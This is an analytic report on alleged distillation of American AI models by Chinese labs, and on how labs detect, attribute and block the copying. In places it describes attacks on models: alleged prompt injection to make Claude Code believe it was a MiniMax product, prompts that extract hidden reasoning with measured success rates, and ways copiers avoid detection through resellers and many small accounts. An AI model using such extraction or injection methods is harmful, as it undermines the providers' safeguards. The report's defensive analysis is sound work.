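| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, since late 2024 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o, since mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and multi-step work in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, and Gemini | M2 |
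| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Programming and multi-step work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product by using prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread its sessions across them.

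SecureWorld lists Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied, and says the campaign contributed to R1 and V3. But all three American models came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and V3 is older still, so they can't have helped train the original versions. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, in which case the list is little help in understanding how DeepSeek built the release that made it famous.

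The agencies also say DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost only $5.6 million to train is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. That is a fair point about what the figure covers, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

It is hard to know how much of the advisory is new evidence. It describes MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and prompts that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, both of which Anthropic had reported in February. The agencies also rely on companies' disclosures for information on proxy networks that run tens of thousands of accounts. Where the advisory and Anthropic agree on such details, the agreement may not be independent confirmation. On Alibaba they describe different events, since the agencies write about late 2025 and Anthropic's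 counts cover April to July 2026.

The agencies' totals are surprisingly low next to Anthropic's. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the low assumption used earlier for the cost of copying, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would come to about 300 billion tokens. "Billions" is technically true but an odd way to describe that amount. The agencies may have counted only the traffic they could confirm themselves, or preferred to give a safe minimum.

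Two of the agencies' broader claims lack published support. CyberScoop reports that they allege distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy. To establish that, they would need to know how much of each firm's training data came from American models and what it contributed, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The agencies also write that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated anything.

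### Replies from the accused firms

The firms have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter, and it did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The Next Web reports that none of the six firms in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence doesn't confirm the accusations, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing.

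Others have answered for the accused companies. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". His argument is about whether distillation is legitimate, not whether Alibaba opened 25,000 false accounts.

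American labs themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop notes. That may weaken the labs' moral position as accusers, but it has no bearing on whether their counts are right.

### What "industrial scale" means

Neither Anthropic's post nor the press accounts of the memo and the advisory give a number of exchanges at which copying becomes industrial. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe "thousands to millions" of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". The low end of that range is too low to distinguish industrial copying from research. Zhang and colleagues sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts for their research on copying safeguards.

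A limit high enough to exclude large business customers would also miss DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. A company with 5,000 programmers who each sent 130 prompts a day would match Alibaba's alleged campaign over the same 45 days, and 130 a day is not extraordinary with tools that send many prompts for each task. Lowering the limit to include DeepSeek would catch a great many ordinary businesses.

The 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly collected could be a serious training set, even though they would be a very small share of the traffic at a lab that serves millions of people. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to train a large version of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek allegedly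 collected thirty times as many answers as those researchers selected.

Anthropic emphasizes patterns across many prompts. One prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which Anthropic interpreted as a way to get more answers without being noticed.

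Coordination separates a campaign from a lone researcher, who needs only an account or two, and from a customer that openly runs thousands of staff accounts under one contract. But it can also lead a lab to blame the wrong party. A proxy reseller controls thousands of accounts on behalf of people who have never met, so signs of coordination may reflect only how the reseller works.

Concealment has a similar weakness as a test of an industrial campaign, because it would also count ordinary users in China, who have to hide too. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them. They also have a financial reason to use resellers, which sometimes charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Researchers who publish their methods would not usually be counted, although even the Shanghai team may have needed an indirect route to o1, since OpenAI had blocked API access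 from China before it released that model.

Narrow targeting is more informative if it refers to what the prompts ask for, because many customers send repetitive prompts. An insurer might use the same template to sort a million claims, and a researcher testing models will ask each one thousands of similar questions. But the insurer doesn't need the model to explain its reasoning in full each time or to grade another model's work. Safety researchers and outside evaluators sometimes do, so they would be the customers most likely to be mistaken for copiers under this criterion. The agencies recognise this problem and recommend that labs treat researchers differently from suspected copiers. SecureWorld warns that judgements based on behaviour can miss copiers as well as flag legitimate users.

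A lab could settle most of these cases if it knew the purpose of the copying. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms are similar. A customer that uses the answers in its own business doesn't break these terms, however many it buys. But server logs record what a customer asked for, not how it used the answers. Anthropic could connect MiniMax's traffic to a product partly because the timing matched MiniMax's public plans, and a lab won't always have such outside evidence.

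Companies that distill American models for commercial use don't always hide it. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one of the papers, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. This may have broken OpenAI's terms, but publishing the method is very different from running a network of 25,000 false accounts.

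A copier can also avoid most of these tests by buying answers that other people have paid for. Uren reports that some resellers sell logs of their customers' requests and responses to Chinese model makers. The lab then sees thousands of programmers asking unrelated questions, and the firm that trains on the answers never sends a prompt. The data would be less well chosen than answers to purpose-written prompts, but the volume could be enormous.

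By these criteria, the February campaigns of MiniMax and DeepSeek differ mainly in size. Anthropic accuses both of using coordinated false accounts, hiding who they were, and asking for material suited to training a competing model. Anthropic's use of "industrial" makes most sense as describing how a firm organises the copying. If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek then belongs in the same category as MiniMax, while open academic work and large ordinary customers fall outside it. Most readers will still take the word to mean enormous volume, which was misleading for DeepSeek until the July figures.

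The ambiguity matters more once penalties depend on the term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be possible for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft", The Straits Times reports. He seems to treat secrecy, scale and theft as separate conditions, but he gave no measure of scale. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security. Unless the final law sets a minimum size, officials will have to decide whether 150,000 exchanges are enough to list a company.

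## How labs detect, attribute and block copying

A lab can see in its logs when thousands of accounts send nearly identical prompts. Identifying the company behind them is harder because the accounts use false names and much of the traffic comes through resellers.

### From odd traffic to a company's name

Remler and Hayum (2026), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sort the clues to copying into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds and pays for the account, where on the internet the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. A lab sees all four when customers use its own API.

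OpenAI's investigation of a campaign in July 2026 began with prompts meant to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot AI.

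Those 4,000 users sent about four requests each over two days. Anthropic's September report describes a similar pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit on each account's usage would have caught neither campaign, so a lab has to compare accounts with one another.

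Labs combine clues because a single one flags too many innocent people. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which copiers run 25,000, and a detection program that catches 95 percent of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the others. All of these numbers are invented for illustration. The program would flag

$$0.95\times 25{,}000=23{,}750\ \text{copiers' accounts},\qquad 0.005\times 9{,}975{,}000=49{,}875\ \text{honest ones}$$

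About two thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. Suppose that 80 percent of the copiers' accounts share a payment card with several others, but only 1 percent of honest accounts do. If the lab acts only on flagged accounts that also share a card, it will act on 19,000 copiers' accounts and about 500 honest ones. This estimate assumes that flagged honest accounts are no more likely to share a card than other honest accounts. A reseller's ordinary customers may break that assumption, since the reseller may have opened all their accounts with the same few cards.

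The lab still has to connect the cluster to a company. Anthropic says it attributed all three February campaigns with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Request metadata is information sent with a prompt, such as when it was sent and by what software. Anthropic doesn't say which of these details it used.

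Anthropic says the metadata let it trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If these matches are right, they are better evidence than a network address, which may belong to a rented server with many users. Metadata can be faked, but someone hiding a campaign seems to have little reason to plant the names of Moonshot's senior staff in it. A match doesn't show whether an employee was acting for the company, though the coordination between accounts makes a private project less likely in DeepSeek's case.

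Anthropic attributed one campaign to MiniMax using metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Timing alone would prove little, because several Chinese firms release programming models every year. But Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic had also identified MiniMax by then, the launch would have tested the attribution, which is stronger evidence than a matching product found afterwards. Anthropic published its account only later, so outsiders can't confirm the order of events.

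Anthropic's industry partners reportedly saw the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. In its post, Anthropic doesn't name the partners or say which cases they confirmed. Their confirmation would be weaker evidence if they found the accounts by searching for indicators that Anthropic gave them.

### What outsiders can check

Neither company has published the logs behind its attributions. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and that the company declined to tell CyberScoop more "for security reasons". Secrecy has a purpose, since copiers who knew what gave them away would change it. But OpenAI could have said how many of the 15,000 users it tied to Moonshot, or how often the extraction worked. Tom's Hardware notes that it gave neither figure. In July,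 Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

Independent researchers have confirmed that the kind of extraction OpenAI describes was possible. They found a related weakness in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI agreed that the weakness was real. Their work doesn't show who exploited it. They ran their tests in early July, around when OpenAI says the first low-volume activity began, so some of that early traffic might have been research. OpenAI says it is unclear whether all the operators were a single actor.

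Anyone can also question a Chinese model and look for traces of an American one. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar answers don't establish that one company trained on another's output. A model can, for example, pick up Claude's phrasing from answers people have posted online. The IBTimes UK article covers a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models. That report cites unnamed people with direct knowledge, and nobody has published records that would confirm it.

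Resellers make attribution harder for the labs too. One of them, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, according to Remler and Hayum. This may just be advertising, but if it is true, a lab that traces a campaign to CloseAI has at least three large suspects and many small ones. The reseller may know which customer sent each prompt, but it makes its money by hiding that. The lab can still read the prompts and pick out those that look like distillation, but to name the customer it needs information that the reseller hasn't removed, such as metadata that identifies an employee. The US agencies say some aggregators strip such metadata automatically.

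Payment details and prompts can also mislead. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and API keys, so the name on the payment may be a victim's. The requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed came from its own customers, so the prompts would look like ordinary users' questions.

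A lab may see nothing when customers use its model through a cloud provider. A request to Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, which promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. Remler and Hayum say this promise may keep developers from seeing many signs of distillation. Amazon can see those signs, but its business depends less than Anthropic's on keeping Claude ahead of rival models.

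### Identity checks and bans

The simplest defence is to make false accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says copiers exploited most. Honest students, researchers and small companies therefore also face stricter checks before they get access.

The labs also close accounts they catch. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands, often within two hours of a campaign's start. At the rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in July, a campaign would still collect about 72,000 exchanges in two hours, nearly half of DeepSeek's total in the February report.

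The number of bans is a poor measure of success because a lab that bans more accounts may just be facing more copiers. Resellers also plan for bans. CloseAI lists "ban cost" with its ordinary operating expenses, and new accounts replace the closed ones.

### Classifiers and usage patterns

Classifiers are programs trained to sort items into categories, and labs use them to identify requests that look like distillation. OpenAI runs classifiers on both prompts and its models' answers. Anthropic has classifiers that look for attempts to draw out step-by-step reasoning, and separate tools that look for coordination between accounts.

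Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, IBTimes UK reports. It also says that the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its platform fell by the same proportion. But Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises, so a campaign that learned to look like normal traffic would also appear as a fall.

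People cited in the press reports say the new restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, Anthropic's safeguards worked, but they also moved some of the copying to a competitor.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also tells labs to compare each account's usage with the price of its subscription, since a team of developers sharing one premium subscription will use far more than one person would. It suggests flagging new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and accounts with the throughput of a large business. According to SecureWorld, the advisory also recommends rate limits, which cap how much an account can request in a given time. These limits slow down a single heavy-use account but do little against thousands of accounts that each send six requests a day.

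Honest users will set off some of these alarms. For example, a programmer who subscribes to meet a deadline may hit his usage limit on the first day. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method it describes also has benign uses, and calls this a significant technical challenge for detection.

Open-model researchers are especially exposed because some of them train on the outputs of closed models. Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that his team distilled them from a mix of open and closed models. He calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. A classifier that used only the prompts would have trouble distinguishing his team from a Chinese competitor.

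### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects little if a copier can talk the model into writing them out anyway.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal test of how often automated attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning. The attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that the results combine six attacker models.

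| Reasoning the attackers wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 percent | 0.2 percent |
| From the current request | 22.9 percent | 0.9 percent |

OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts on 24 and 25 July. If the rates for earlier requests applied to them, the expected successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and chose the attackers. A determined lab with months to experiment may succeed more often than those attackers did.

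The improvement came from several changes at once. OpenAI trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers, and tied the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. This could inconvenience developers whose programs edit or shorten old messages for ordinary reasons, because the model loses its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has also added checks that can hold back text while the model is producing it, which may delay some answers.

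How much copiers lose without the full reasoning is less clear. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One was trained on the exact reasoning traces, and the other on what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the initial training, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the most computing tested. With less computing, the other student did better, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that summaries reveal a good deal, which fits the finding in *The Distillation Game* that students learn something from them.

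Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest users. When they get a wrong answer, they can't read the full working to find the mistake, and a summary may leave out the step that failed.

### Altering the answers

A lab can also keep serving a suspected copier but make the responses less useful as training data. The advisory recommends that labs "subtly alter responses" in such cases. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style.

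Ma and colleagues' rewritten mathematics solutions, described earlier, show how strong the effect can be. But the typical rewrite was only two words long, and it would teach a pupil about as little of the method as it taught the student model. A lab would want a change that hurts training much more than it makes the text less useful to readers, and the experiment doesn't show that such a change exists.

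The agencies want labs to make these changes without telling the suspect. They report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures, and a copier who noticed the change could switch accounts. Labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, though, because an evaluator might otherwise publish test scores for a deliberately weakened model. This exception gives copiers a reason to pose as researchers, and Anthropic says they have already abused security research programmes to gain access.

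Secret changes do the most harm when the lab suspects the wrong customer. A company that pays full price for a difficult task could get shallow reasoning and never learn why. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them, since the agencies published the recommendation.

### Marks that a student might inherit

A lab could instead leave the answers useful but mark them statistically. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model leans slightly towards the preferred half. A reader doesn't notice, but someone with the key can count. If $g$ of $n$ tokens come from the preferred half, the test is

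$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Unmarked text should have about half its tokens in the preferred half, so $z$ stays near zero. A student trained on marked answers may pick up a faint preference for the same tokens. If it chooses them 51 percent of the time, $z$ is only about 0.6 in 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens $z$ is about 6.3, which has less than a one in a billion probability of happening by chance if the tokens are independent. Anyone who can query the suspected model enough times can collect that much text.

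Student models can pick up hidden habits from a teacher model, as the work on subliminal transfer described earlier indicates. It is less clear whether a deliberate mark would survive a real copying campaign, because copiers mix data from several teachers, reword answers and continue training afterwards, and each of these steps would weaken the mark. Marking also gives honest users slightly worse answers, because the model sometimes uses a word the mark favors instead of the best one. Computer code is harder to mark because often only one token is correct.

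This method would let a court or an independent laboratory check an accusation by repeating the count, if the lab gave it the key. Anthropic doesn't list such a mark among its evidence for the February attributions. Even a clear result would show only that a model had learned from Claude's answers, not whether its developer ran false accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller or collected the answers from public websites.

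### Sharing between labs

A copier who splits requests among OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud reveals only part of the campaign to each company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about such attempts, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which members exchange such information.

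When Remler and Hayum described the forum in June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member, although the agencies later listed its Grok models among the alleged targets. Remler and Hayum want the forum to admit aggregators such as OpenRouter. An aggregator may send customers' requests to a lab under its own credentials, so it can hold the only record of which customer made each request.

US antitrust law makes the companies cautious about sharing information, because authorities are suspicious of competitors who exchange information about their customers or jointly decide whom to refuse. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. It is uncertain whether these protections cover distillation, because distillers misuse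 a commercial service without breaking into a network or planting malware. Remler and Hayum want the two agencies to state in guidance that companies may share signs of distillation.

Separately, the Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property". Whether that exception allows routine sharing across an industry is unsettled.

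Remler and Hayum suggest that companies reduce the privacy problem by sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from text. Two labs that received the same prompt would get the same hash, so they could find the match without showing each other the prompt. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist videos and images. The method may work less well for distillation, because changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, and the prompts Anthropic describes arrived in many variations. The labs would need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar, and those reveal more about what customers wrote.

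The advisory calls for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity, but SecureWorld notes that it doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If one lab wrongly flags a customer, that customer can currently go to another lab, but may lose that option if the labs act on each other's lists.

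Remler and Hayum also want the NSA to tell companies who is behind anonymous accounts and reseller networks, without revealing how it knows. That could settle cases that a lab can't settle from its own logs. But the public would then be given accusations based on unpublished records from both the company and the NSA.

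## How much copied output has helped Chinese models

US agencies and Anthropic say that copied output has helped Chinese developers a great deal, but neither has published a measurement of the effect. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six accused firms' model development, and say it significantly shortens their timelines and lowers their costs. Anthropic claims that these labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". But in his April memo, Kratsios conceded that copies fall short of the original.

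Two prominent sceptics of distillation's importance build models themselves. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve in the later stages of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, written by a Zyphra developer, expresses doubt that losing access to American models would hamper those labs massively. Both men's teams distil from other models, so they have an interest in the practice staying respectable, much as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite.

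The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Suppose a lab would need three more months to build its next model without copied data. Anthropic could fairly say that the lab's progress depends in significant part on copying, and the sceptics could fairly say that the lab would have built the model anyway. The important question is how much time and money the copying saves, and none of these claims includes a figure for either.

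### Judging the benefit by the effort

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Remler and Hayum reason similarly that, because the accused firms are competent and compete in a cutthroat market, distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not helping them.

That is a good reason to think copying is worth the money, but it doesn't show how much copying helps. On the assumptions used earlier, the answers in MiniMax's February campaign would have cost at most about $6.5 million, which a modest improvement could justify. Some of the traffic may also have had a purpose other than distillation, since the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software. That would help MiniMax by making its engineers faster.

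The amount of text is better evidence. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. His own team's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he considers ten times that reasonable.

Remler and Hayum compare the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek's R1. They write that even if the three accused firms had split the copied text equally, each share would exceed this "by orders of magnitude". But a third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The split was also unequal, and under Lambert's assumptions DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than the estimate for R1.

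Lambert therefore expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4. That judgement made sense in February, but it doesn't account for the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Under the same assumptions, those exchanges amount to 121 to 303 billion tokens, comparable to the amount he called substantial.

Remler and Hayum also cite Chinese researchers, such as Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This is an informed opinion, but a researcher who wants more domestic research has a reason to exaggerate the reliance.

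American labs pay companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China's equivalent industry is less developed, and Remler and Hayum suggest that Chinese labs may be getting this material from American models instead.

The Zyphra developer agrees that they do, but thinks it is mainly because models are cheaper and less trouble than people. China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. The investor Kevin Xu similarly argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that supplying training data is a low-margin business and easy to enter, so he expects Chinese suppliers to appear if labs need them. He thinks an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi that have valuable data of their own. If Xu and the Zyphra developer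 are right, the small size of China's data industry suggests that its labs use distillation now, but not that they couldn't manage without it.

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than Elon Musk's xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Few of them have come close to the frontier, so the accused firms must have something those groups lack, such as more computing power, better engineers or a much larger collection of answers.

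### What experiments found

The first careful experiments found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident, well-organised style but did not become much more accurate. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but on standard tests of knowledge and ability, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

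Targeted copying was an exception. Training only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions similar to those on a test improved the students' scores a lot, while training on 100,000 of its answers to general requests did not improve them. The campaigns that Anthropic describes are targeted in this way.

Copying became much more effective once the models being copied wrote out their reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers for 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics. The researchers then used this material to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 percent. A method for making the trained model reason for longer raised the score to 57 percent.

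The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on a thousand examples picked at random from the same pool gave a score of 37 percent, and training on the entire pool of 59,000 gave 53 percent, only one question more than the selected thousand. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab benefited. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 150 times as many as the *s1* team needed for a large improvement.

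But the *s1* team started with a model that had no training in long reasoning, and they suspect it already had much of the ability from its earlier training. If so, the thousand examples trained it to use that ability. A lab with a good reasoning model has already made this gain, so another thousand examples would help it much less.

DeepSeek ran the most useful comparison for this dispute. It trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and the 32-billion-weight Qwen scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen base model of the same size scored only 47 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the examples. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's output worked far better than reinforcement learning alone and needed much less computing. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger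 base models and more reinforcement learning.

Remler and Hayum report that Epoch AI has also measured some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. This fits Lambert's view that copying can bring "massive performance boosts" in areas where a lab doesn't yet have a full training process. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and use them to get started.

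The training that follows that start has changed. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier labs now use distillation to combine several of their own models. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each skill, such as programming or using tools, and then have a single student model learn from all of them. The student typically trains on its own attempts, using the teachers' probabilities for each token, which a customer of a closed model can't get. In his summer analysis, Lambert argues that these extra steps make it harder to tell what the first copied examples contributed.

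### DeepSeek's account of R1

The question matters most for R1 because it was DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, and the company had the most to gain from another developer's reasoning traces while building it. DeepSeek described R1's training in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The researchers began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. They gave the base version of V3 problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it any examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from under 16 percent to more than 70. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added thousands of example solutions before further reinforcement learning. The Zyphra developer treats R1-Zero as proof that a lab can develop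 a model's reasoning without copying another model's, though less efficiently.

R1-Zero doesn't rule out copying, since V3 might have learned from American models before the experiment began. In material published with the paper, DeepSeek said that V3's base training used ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denied adding such answers deliberately. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

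DeepSeek has not released the training data, so its denials rest on its word. The accusers haven't published proof either. OpenAI alleged after R1's release that DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing their reasoning. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. It also reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation. If the Microsoft researchers were right, DeepSeek had OpenAI output it could train on, but this doesn't establish that it used that output for R1 or how much the output helped.

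Many of the models that the agencies list as R1's teachers came out too late to have been used in its training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time and could have supplied ordinary answers, but neither produced the kind of long reasoning traces that made R1 famous.

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples to train R1. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the method were good evidence that DeepSeek hadn't needed those examples. That seems right, because the reproductions make it hard to argue that DeepSeek could only have built R1 by copying, though they can't establish what it did in 2024.

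### Whether Kimi K3 had time to learn from Fable 5

The agencies make an unusually specific claim about Moonshot, that it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no effect on K3, because there wasn't enough time. Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Thirty-seven days is enough to collect a lot of answers, and training on them could also be quick. But Lambert says a long process of filtering, generating more data and reinforcement learning normally follows, which would be hard to fit into that time. Moonshot might have added Fable 5's answers late in its model's development to improve a few weak areas. In that case, the agencies could be right that it used a significant amount of data, and Lambert could be nearly right about the effect.

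The older Claude and GPT models on the agencies' list had more time to influence K3. But the list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed false accounts to train on its outputs.

### The lag behind American models

If copying were very effective, one might expect Chinese models to follow American ones closely. Three estimates put the delay at four to eight months. Just Security's estimate is an average for Chinese models since 2023. Epoch AI (2026) compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

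| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Chinese and American frontier models, since 2023 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |

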